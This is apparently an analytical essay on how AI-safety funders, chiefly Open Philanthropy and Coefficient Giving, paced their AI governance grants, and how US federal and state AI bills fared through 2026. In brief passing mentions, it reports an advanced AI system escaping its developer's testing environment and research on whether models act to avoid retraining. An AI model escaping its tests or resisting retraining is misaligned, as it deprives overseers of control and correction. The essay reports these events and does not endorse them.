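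Patience also made sense because Muehlhauser expected to have time. In 2021 he wrote about a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people would make the decisions that most affected how advanced AI turned out. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of the most important decisions to come from technology and security officials in a few countries, the technology companies with the most computing power, and perhaps a few chipmakers.

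He advised people to prepare for senior roles in those places by building credibility over many years of useful service, learning how governments and companies work, and studying the problem until they knew what to push for. The middle of his range was 2042 or 2043, so somebody who joined an agency in 2021 could have expected to have about two decades to become influential. On that timetable, funding a fellowship made more sense than funding a draft bill, which would go out of date.

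ChatGPT came out the following year. This does not refute the guess, because Muehlhauser was predicting when the most consequential decisions would happen, not when politicians would first take an interest. He also noted that many important decisions might come earlier, and his range started in 2025, so he allowed that the most consequential ones could come within a few years. But anyone who planned around the middle of that range was poorly prepared for the surge of political attention in 2023, because the people they had trained were still junior.

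### The shocks of 2022

Money briefly seemed plentiful in 2022. That February, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the Future Fund. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, although some recipients may never have received the money. That was more than 40% of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk in the whole year. Berger later admitted that Open Philanthropy had "very wrongly" predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. A funder that believed this would naturally worry more about finding good people than about finding money.

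FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before the release of ChatGPT. Some organisations lost grants they had planned around, and others had to return money they had already received. Open Philanthropy helped some of these organisations.

Open Philanthropy had less to give because its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely due to a drop in the price of Moskovitz's Meta shares. By March 2024 its assets had recovered to about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

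These two shocks gave Open Philanthropy opposing reasons about how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to spending are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money in a field adds about the same amount of good. The value of one more dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total. The Future Fund's collapse cut the total that Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive by more than half, which more than doubled the estimated value of the next dollar and was a reason to give more. But Open Philanthropy was also poorer, and it wanted to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era, so it raised the standard that grants in this area had to meet.

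Open Philanthropy also paused new funding commitments on catastrophic risks while it took stock, and the pause was in force in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Some awards are nevertheless dated December 2022, including $239,061 for a policy fellowship at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023, but it expanded that year more by hiring staff than by giving money. Berger wrote in March 2024 that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not yet increased much.

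## What do funders now say about their pace?

No large funder seems to have said publicly that it spent too slowly on AI governance before 2023. Open Philanthropy has admitted to being slow on hiring, technical research in 2024 and, in one case, lead poisoning, and people often conflate these admissions. Its outside critics complain more about what it chose to fund and how it chose than about its speed.

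### Too few people to make the grants

Berger made the earliest of these admissions in March 2024, in the same review that called the grantees "well-prepared". He regretted that hiring had fallen far behind the growth in grantmaking, which left Open Philanthropy with too few people to take all the opportunities that appeared once the public and governments became interested in AI. He did not regret the early AI grants, because he thought that without them fewer people with experience of AI would have been in a position to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

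This is the closest Berger has come in writing to admitting a mistake about the years before 2023, but it covers pandemics and field-building as well as AI governance. It also concerns a shortage of staff, not of money or nerve. Berger pointed out that other funders had neglected these risks for so long that few experienced people were available to hire. He also blamed Open Philanthropy. Its four most senior people on catastrophic risks had all been there for at least five years, which suggested to him that it had not given enough others the chance to lead.

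Hiring too slowly does not necessarily mean spending too slowly, and grants for catastrophic risks rose sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. But a busy grantmaker can renew an old grant much more easily than help somebody start an organisation. Berger made this point two years later in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), writing that creating a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more in the end. If Open Philanthropy was short of staff before 2023, it probably missed out on new policy groups more than on anything else, though Berger has not drawn that conclusion in public.

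Berger admitted two other mistakes in the 2024 review, including a slow start on lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy had considered working on the problem since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but took another two and a half years to begin in earnest. Berger said it had been "risk-averse" and had kept waiting for more information, which he took as a general warning against "mistakes of omission". That warning may not carry over to AI governance, where Open Philanthropy's stated reason for caution was that it could not tell which policies would help. Hardly anyone doubts that children are better off with less lead in their blood.

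The other mistake was helping to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. Berger regretted not objecting, because the purchase embarrassed many people who had nothing to do with it. He was less worried that the grant would no longer meet Open Philanthropy's standard, because if expected funding halves and none of your past grants look worse, he wrote, "you weren't spending aggressively enough before".

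### Technical research in 2024

The words "too slow" come from Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. He was writing about the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024, and gave three reasons for it:

- It had struggled to hire qualified senior people. A search for an outsider with long experience of technical safety failed.
- The results of its earlier technical grants had disappointed it.
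- It did not notice quickly enough that better AI models were making the research more productive. Researchers could now test some predictions on real systems, such as whether a model would act to avoid retraining, which they had previously only been able to argue about.

Only the trouble with hiring has an obvious counterpart in governance before 2023. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been "slow to act", but this refers to the same technical work, so it should not count as a separate admission.

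Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical grants from late 2023, told 80,000 Hours that she had wanted to understand the research well enough to defend each new grant on its merits, and accepted that this would mean making fewer of them in the short term. Renewals and proposals from people she knew got a quicker review. Most of the careful work went into one call for proposals to test AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants, about half of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety in 2024. Cotra was fairly happy with the result, but conceded that a sceptic could say she should have put in much less effort and funded twice as much across ten areas.

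Her account also shows how the staff shortage made hiring harder. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, left around the time she moved from research to grantmaking, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI and had less time to debate her plans. She found it hard to hire people for an approach she had not fully worked out. When several colleagues helped with the call for tests, she suspected she might have got through the grants faster alone.

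Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, gave a similar explanation, writing that the work had been "too bottlenecked" by the number of grantmakers. But Favaloro added that when Open Philanthropy looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

In 2025, Berger also said that Open Philanthropy had "probably been too slow" to hire someone to work on preventing the theft of AI model weights. It had recognised the risk early, but for "recent years" nobody there had clearly been in charge of the problem. Protecting weights is partly a policy question, and the 2023 executive order required companies to report how they did it. The gap at Open Philanthropy may go back further, but Berger did not say when it began.

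### Looking back on the years before ChatGPT

When Open Philanthropy's leaders do write about the early years, they explain their choices without apologising for them. In 2025, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, described the same uncertainty as Muehlhauser had in 2020, and added that Open Philanthropy had left grantees a good deal of freedom. Berger and Oehlsen considered it an advantage that many of the grantees disagreed about what the danger was.

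Berger's letter of March 2026 comes closest to judging the pace. He wrote that early AI work was "bottlenecked at first by both a lack of talent and strategic clarity". This agrees with what Muehlhauser wrote in 2021, but Berger did not say whether Open Philanthropy could have done more about either shortage. His main example of an early success is a summer programme that received its first $250,000 in 2019. It started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people at a time, mostly for technical research. He gave no governance example in similar detail.

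By September 2026 Berger was more confident, telling Ben Smith of Semafor that recent progress in AI made the early bets look "quite prescient". *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) also reports an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, with Coefficient Giving expected to be one of the two main channels for the money. An organisation hoping to advise the donors has a strong interest in a reputation for foresight. Berger has less personal reason to defend the AI grants, because he was working on global health when most of them were made. By his own account, he initially doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

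Muehlhauser, who ran the governance grants, does not seem to have published a judgement on their pace since 2023. But in forum posts collected as *lukeprog's quick takes*, he argued that most concrete progress came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for AI companies, and export controls on chips. That would tend to vindicate his own grants, which went largely to people doing such work. But he also thought that a lack of political will was now the greatest barrier to reducing the danger, and said people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue for that view loudly and often. He had put very little money into public argument before 2023.

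Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a less flattering explanation for the early pace. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he suggested that the people who controlled the money before ChatGPT expected powerful AI to be more than 30 years away and put the chance of ruin below 10%. He admitted he was an outsider and asked for evidence that anyone more worried had real power over large grants. If he is right, Open Philanthropy was slow because it misjudged the danger, and a larger staff would not have helped much.

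Muehlhauser, who had influence over the grants but not the final say, was more worried than Yudkowsky's description allows. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His considered view, which gave weight to other people's opinions, was less certain. In 2021, his central guess was that the decisive years, if they came this century, would begin in only about two decades. Cotra said in her interview that she spent her first six or seven years at Open Philanthropy researching when transformative AI might arrive and how it could take over, because Karnofsky wanted to understand those questions thoroughly. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's leaders had not ignored the question of timing, though they may have been wrong about it.

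Some critics think Open Philanthropy's worst early mistake was its grant to OpenAI. When Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers in 2026, one reader replied that the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what went wrong. Open Philanthropy spent that $30 million early and partly for the sake of governance, so the complaint suggests that faster spending would not necessarily have produced better results.

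### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in giving for AI technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026, Berger had hoped for a dramatic rise in AI giving that year but warned that it might not come.

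It is hard to tell how much of this growth went to governance, because the announcement does not list governance among the kinds of work in the total. Funding for technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. (The 2024 figure is slightly below Berger's earlier "roughly $50 million".) Green-Lowe put Open Philanthropy's governance giving at more than $100 million a year by mid-2025. That would be at least four times the 2022 figure of about $24 million, though the two figures probably count different things.

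Coefficient Giving sped up partly by changing how it makes decisions. Oehlsen, who took over the AI grants in March 2025, said that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and that investigations are shorter. One mathematician got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research.

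Oehlsen gave two reasons for the hurry. She had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and she expected a wave of new donors. She argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The same argument would have applied before 2023 to any group that would be needed once governments took an interest, but Oehlsen used it only to explain present policy.

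Coefficient Giving is still short of staff. One grantmaker who left its governance team in early 2026, after two and a half years, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full-time. With more than $1 billion to give away that year, each would be responsible for at least $17 million to $33 million on average. This person had regularly seen governance proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund fail, or wait too long, because nobody had time to look at them properly. This is the clearest insider account of governance work going unfunded, but it covers only the period from late 2023 onward. The former grantmaker was also trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers. So was the colleague who warned in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker could leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

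A reader who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances, found this hard to believe. The fund hires people for a month or two to give millions of dollars to groups that look good and need money. The reader asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. The recruiter answered that some groups wanted to depend less on one donor, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet the standard, and that staff could not reinvestigate every grantee every few months. The new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

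EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has also decided that it needs more staff. One of that fund's grantmakers had said that most of them were "very part-time". In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the organisation announced a new fund with a full-time team, after concluding that its animal welfare fund succeeded mainly because somebody started running it full-time.

Muehlhauser thought the problem in right-of-centre policy work was a lack of good proposals. He wrote after the 2024 US election that his team had looked for right-of-centre groups for years and had found few that seemed likely to reduce the danger, although millions of dollars were available for them. Good Ventures had said it was the wrong funder for some of this advocacy, so his team recommended such groups to other donors. A critic replied that this reluctance discouraged people from founding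 conservative groups, and that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could run them. Both could be right, since founders who do not expect funding rarely write proposals.

These statements blame different shortages at different times.

| Who | Period | Kind of work | What was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Berger's letter of 2026) | The early years, from 2015 | All AI work | Talent and strategic clarity |
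| Berger, March 2024 | Mainly 2019 to 2023 | All catastrophic risks | Staff |
| Berger, March 2025 | 2024 | Technical research | Senior staff, and confidence in the returns |
| Favaloro | About 2023 and 2024 | Technical research | Staff, and to some extent good proposals |
| lukeprog (Muehlhauser) | The years up to 2024 | Right-of-centre policy work | Good proposals |
| Former Coefficient Giving grantmaker | Late 2023 to early 2026 | Governance | Staff |

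### How the grantmakers chose

Green-Lowe complains that the money went to the wrong kind of work because funders had no disciplined way of comparing grants. Green-Lowe had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for things like enrolling clients in health insurance. In June 2025 Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders should publish similar scoring systems. Grantmakers could still overrule a score but would have to explain why. Otherwise, Green-Lowe argued, grantmakers who had mostly been researchers themselves would keep choosing research over advocacy because it felt familiar.

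Rejections that the Center for AI Policy received in 2024 and 2025 support part of this. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and it gave no scores and didn't explain how it had judged either. It did publish criteria, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. The fund rated applications from −5 to +5 and funded those that averaged above a threshold, most recently 2.9, but did not specify what earned a point. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

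Green-Lowe had a stake in this, since the Center for AI Policy was closing for lack of money. But the emails are evidence that the process was informal, and other applicants reported similar experiences. Green-Lowe also sent the essay to the five largest funders a week before publication, and says none of their corrections changed the main point.

The evidence that informality caused a bias towards research is weaker. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it set an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby, because such grants were more sensitive and got worse tax treatment, which made donors scarce. A scoring system would not change the tax rules. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote that it knew of more promising work in AI policy than its donors could fund. So money was short for lobbying and some other policy work in 2025, even while Open Philanthropy was struggling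 to hire enough people to make grants.

Some grantmakers defended their methods. One worried that groups would chase whatever the score measured, such as by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe answered that a score could include the quality of meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe's examples from ordinary charities show that some do. Another manager there had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

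That difficulty is the best reply to Green-Lowe. A funder can score a homeless shelter by counting the people sleeping in clean beds, which is close to what the funder wants. Nobody knows how many research papers or meetings with officials it takes to prevent a disaster. Green-Lowe accepted that AI governance gives funders very little feedback, and argued that if they could not compare individual grants even roughly, they should fund every plausible advocacy project, because advocacy was the most effective category. But a funder that cannot estimate the value of one grant to within a factor of ten can hardly rank whole categories. Even so, with written criteria, applicants would have known what to aim for, and outsiders could more easily have spotted a preference for research.

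A critic in a LessWrong discussion came closest to accusing Open Philanthropy of a failure of nerve over policy. The critic said they had seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers, apparently because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The critic thought the culture around Open Philanthropy punished action more than inaction, and that a project like the 2023 extinction statement might never have happened if its organisers had been closer to Open Philanthropy and had needed to defend their plans in ten-page documents.

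Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and Berger has cited that same statement as one of the successes of Open Philanthropy's grantees, so the funding at least did not prevent the statement. The critic did not name or date the blocked efforts, thought the blocking had become less severe over time, and acknowledged that some of it might have stopped people from doing damage.

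## Would earlier spending have bought more influence?

Earlier spending would probably have given the community better draft proposals and more experienced staff in 2023, but probably not a federal law on catastrophic risk. Money affects policy only indirectly. It funds training for people who then take posts and write proposals, and officials decide whether to adopt those proposals. More money helps only at the steps where a lack of money is limiting progress.

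### Where money was the obstacle

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy was short of suitable candidates and staff time, not money. Training can increase the number of suitable candidates, but slowly. In 2024, during a large hiring round, Berger still thought that Open Philanthropy's recruits for work on catastrophic risks might be too junior.

Some advocacy groups ran short of money, at least later on. The Center for AI Policy took all of 2024 to build a staff of ten, hiring one or two people at a time because its budget was small and uncertain. An experienced lobbyist with a mortgage is also unlikely to leave a secure job for a group with a 12-month grant. A five-year commitment like the one CSET received in 2019 might have helped such a group more than a larger one-year grant.

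Finding posts for trained people seems to have been easier. Congressional offices already wanted more fellows than the programmes could supply, so a larger group in 2021 would probably have found places. More lawyers would have helped with proposals for outside audits, but not with those for licensing, where experts still disagreed about the basics.

Money had the least effect on the final decision. Biden's staff already wanted to act and could do so without a vote in Congress. A statute needed majorities in both chambers and, in the Senate, usually 60 votes. If Congress was not going to pass anything, twice as many good drafts would not have changed that, though they might have helped an agency or a state.

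### A head start of one or two years

Hilton estimates that the field had 107 full-time governance workers. If it had started growing *t* years earlier, where *t* is one or two, it would have had 107 × (1 + *g*)^*t* by the end of 2022, assuming annual growth of *g*.

| Annual growth | Head start | Governance FTE, end of 2022 | Advocates among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 107 | 23 |
| 30% | One year | 139 | 30 |
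| 30% | Two years | 181 | 39 |
| 50% | One year | 161 | 35 |
| 50% | Two years | 241 | 52 |

The last column applies Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate. If that ratio held, a year's head start at 30% growth would add 32 people, only seven of them advocates. If funders had hired all 32 as advocates, the number of advocates would have risen from 23 to 55. The extra people's roles would therefore have mattered at least as much as their number.

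A wealthy funder could have afforded any of these scenarios. The first technology policy fellows cost about $191,000 each. At that rate, 32 people would cost about $6 million a year, and the largest scenario, with 134 extra people, would cost about $26 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave in governance grants in 2022. Berger put Open Philanthropy's annual giving to all causes at more than $750 million by early 2024.

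Neither growth rate is reliable, though. The 30% comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, where McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical headcount from 2010 to 2025. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field grows, and 30% can only be a rough average. The model also uses each organisation's present size for every year since it opened, so the line mostly tracks when organisations opened.

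The 50% is Berger's estimate of how fast the set of grants worth funding had been growing across all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Berger saw early signs that this growth was slowing. The estimate does not measure growth in the number of people.

Both rates also give everyone equal weight, although a Senate aide will trust a newcomer less than someone who has been useful for years. Suppose it takes three years to become credible. If the field grew by 30% a year and nobody left, about 49 of the 107 people at the end of 2022 had been there for at least three years. At 50% growth, only about 32 had, because a larger share of the field would have joined recently.

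Money that arrived in 2021 could not have added anyone to that experienced group by the end of 2022. Even adding the extra junior staff by then would have required very fast hiring. At 30% growth, the field had about 82 people at the end of 2021, so it would have had to grow by 69% in 2022 to reach 139. A funder who wanted experienced advocates in 2023 needed to start hiring by about 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET.

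### What doubling a small budget is worth

Under Open Philanthropy's default assumption of logarithmic returns, the value of a field's work is *k* × ln *B*, where *B* is its budget and *k* is a constant. Doubling the budget therefore adds *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, whatever its starting size.

On this assumption, doubling the 2022 governance budget from $24 million to $48 million would have done as much good as doubling a later budget from $100 million to $200 million, with less than a quarter of the extra money. This is the best theoretical argument for spending earlier, although the last dollar added would have done half as much good as the first.

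If staff numbers follow the same curve, a one-year head start at 30% annual growth is worth 38% of a doubling (ln 1.3 / ln 2 ≈ 0.38), and a two-year head start at 50% annual growth is worth 117% of a doubling.

The formula fits spending on legislation less well than spending on, say, research. It assumes, as Berger stated, that funders pay for the better opportunities first, which is hard to do when nobody agrees which policies are good. A bill also either passes or fails, so going from two competent drafters to four might achieve nothing for years and then decide the outcome in a week. And if the policy turns out to be harmful, *k* is negative, and each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of harm.

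### Bigger field, weaker laws

The community was much larger by 2025, even allowing for McAleese's broader definition. If staff numbers mattered most, later results should have been much better than those of 2023.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first big test. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The sponsors included two small organizations: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth advocacy group Encode. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five non-technical staff at the Center and seven at Encode. With a willing legislator and allies elsewhere, they helped get the bill to the governor's desk about seven months after it was introduced.

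The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

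Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million.

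The table compares these measures with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer reports serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditors | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the largest developers |
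| Limits on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | Some emergency powers |

Both laws that passed were weaker than the bill that a smaller field had got through the California legislature a year earlier. They require companies to disclose more, but neither requires them to let an outsider check what they disclose. Of the main ideas from 2023, incident reporting and published safety plans became law, while compulsory audits and licensing did not.

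More staff probably wouldn't have prevented the veto, since the bill had already passed both houses and the decision was Newsom's alone. In 2025 the text had changed more than the size of the campaign. Wiener left out the provisions that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. But the first attempt probably helped the second. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on AI policy, and their report recommended greater transparency, which gave him a reason to sign the new transparency bill.

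The two states also had advantages over Washington that were unrelated to staff. In each, Democrats controlled the governorship and both houses, and a bill could pass the senate with less than 60% of the vote. Most of the American community's policy staff dealt with Congress, which passed no comparable law in the same period. Berger judged that there was less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, although the field had grown since.

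### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is better evidence of what staff can add, because its text changed quickly while the number of advocates could hardly have changed. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two members then spent seven weeks collecting criticism and rewriting the draft.

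The bill they introduced on 23 July overrides state law much less than the earlier version. Representative Trahan's office credits the change partly to Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that backed the bill once states could keep their rules on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The new version also has firmer rules on audits and incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10^26 operations and a new under secretary of commerce to enforce the rules. The very largest developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors.

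*What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office, collects praise from about a dozen organisations and experts, several of them from the catastrophic-risk community. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A sponsor's press office picks the kindest comments, but several of these people had criticised the June draft and still listed faults in the new one. Their praise is good evidence that organisations with lawyers on hand can improve a bill within weeks. In 2023 the community took from April to July to get from lists of ideas to one careful paper, which was not a bill.

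Events outside the community helped set the pace. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, a push that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributed to alarm about AI. The power to stop a release had been too controversial for either state law a year before, and a dangerous incident did more to advance it than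 three years of hiring had.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Bullock thought passing it "a pretty heavy lift". Like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then. The Democrats who won both chambers in November want to move quickly. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, promised compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Senator John Hickenlooper told both men in a letter dated 19 November that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

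### Would a finished bill have passed in 2023?

The case for more advocates and drafters rests on timing. Berger dates the rise of an explicit, well-organised lobby against AI safety rules to 2024. In the summer of 2023, the heads of the leading companies were asking for regulation, Schumer wanted a bipartisan bill, and Blumenthal and Hawley had a one-page framework that never became a bill that year. Ten experienced people with a finished text could have given them a bill. It would not have needed a separate vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every December and members often attach measures to it that could not pass alone. A short clause putting the reporting duty from Biden's order into law might have fitted there, and Trump could not have revoked it on his own. California shows that a team of about this size can get a bill far through the legislative process.

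Advocates might also have persuaded the Senate to discuss AI in public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer's closed forums left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or of why Congress needed to act. But they and Encode had asked Schumer for public hearings in June 2023, and he still held the forums in private. The same request from more people might also have failed.

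One reason to doubt that earlier spending would have bought more influence is that Congress also failed to pass other AI bills, on deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk systems and protection of personal data. These bills had written text, sponsors and, as Hickok and Rotenberg note, support in both parties. Some dealt with harms that any politician could picture, including harm to politicians. If catastrophic-risk legislation had failed mainly for lack of drafters, some of these bills should have passed.

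Schumer blamed Republicans for walking out of the negotiations. The House could do little to help that autumn, since it removed its speaker on 3 October 2023 and took three weeks to choose another. There had also been no large public harm from AI to push Congress to act. Later events make a law in 2023 look even less likely, because Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by late 2026. By then the community had several times as many staff, a finished bill with sponsors from both parties and a real incident to point to. In an NBC exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills and jobs.

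The second case is stronger for anything like licensing. For a narrow reporting law, the answer depends on how much earlier spending would have raised the chance of passage, which nobody knows. Ten people for two years would have cost about $3.8 million at the fellowship's rate, though experienced lobbyists cost more. If they had raised the chance by five percentage points, the cost would have been $76 million per expected law, less than Open Philanthropy gave CSET. With an increase of only one point, it would have been $382 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023.

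## Would earlier spending have fixed policy around ideas from before large language models?

If earlier spending had produced a law, it might have been the wrong one. Before ChatGPT, many people who wrote about AI policy imagined narrower systems than the ones governments faced in 2023, and legislators rarely rewrite a major law soon after passing it. The European Union's AI Act is the best test of this risk, because the European Commission drafted it before ChatGPT and legislators finished it afterwards. The draft suited general-purpose models badly, but negotiators changed it. The EU now has binding rules for the most capable models, while the United States has no federal law on them. Early spending on people, institutions and drafts therefore probably carried only a small risk of fixing policy around old ideas, though a finished statute would have carried a larger one.

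### How people pictured AI between 2015 and 2021

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of the most impressive systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error instead. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains the method. The program started with rough estimates of which moves were good and improved on them by searching through many possible continuations. It then trained on the results until its unaided estimates came closer to what the search had found, and repeated the cycle. Anyone worried about catastrophe could imagine a similar cycle producing an agent that improved itself beyond human control.

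Other people worried about limited systems in dangerous settings. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave the example of narrow AI systems automating key parts of American and Russian nuclear command and causing an accidental war. The Commission's 2021 draft law was also about particular uses, though mostly civilian ones such as hiring and policing.

States also featured heavily. By 2017, people in the community planning AI strategy were debating how governments should regulate lethal autonomous weapons, whether they should set up national AI laboratories, and how to avoid an arms race. A related fear was that a government would build the decisive system in secret. Bullock (2026) still lists a clandestine military project among the ways advanced AI might arrive.

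Language models already existed, but they were weak. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and at first released only part of it, fearing misuses such as fake news articles and automated spam. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later at Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with much better models.

ChatGPT and its successors changed what a law had to deal with. One product could translate, write software and answer medical questions, so a regulator had no single use to assess. Anyone could use it, and misuse turned out to depend heavily on convenience. Clark recalled that OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, although few others had OpenAI's skills. Much of the disruptive use, Clark said, came only with simple interfaces.

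Researchers could also test a finished model for danger before its release, which they could not do with an imaginary agent. Berger and Oehlsen list hacking and biological research among the abilities worth testing.

### The lock-in argument

Lock-in is a state in which early choices of concept, law or institution become costly to change. Applied to AI governance, the argument goes like this:

1. Advocates win a law early and write it in the terms they have, such as the "intended purpose" of an AI system.
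2. An agency hires staff to apply those terms. Lawyers and auditors learn them, companies design their procedures around them, and people build careers on knowing them.
3. The technology changes, and the terms no longer pick out the dangerous systems.
4. Anyone who wants to change the law has to persuade people who have invested in it, and needs another moment when legislators are paying attention. The bad rule stays, or the better one arrives years late.

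Nobody seems to have argued in detail that faster spending before 2023 would have had this effect, so this argument is reconstructed from parts that several people have made. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) applied the general logic to effective altruism's own choices, such as whether to ally with a political party. It defined a decision's reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, and recommended caution where that cost is high and people expect to learn more.

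A commenter on *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care*, a 2021 guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that new institutions might lock in features chosen before people understood AI well. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly warns that mistakes in hasty laws on AI companions "harden" and outlast the technology. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht recalls that Singapore's heavy guns were set up for a naval attack from the south, but the Japanese army came by bicycle from the north.

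Clark put it most strongly, writing that "policy is a ratchet" because governments seldom give power back. He preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future to ideas designed for a particular future. He was arguing against licences for AI developers, among other things, and his own company would have needed a licence.

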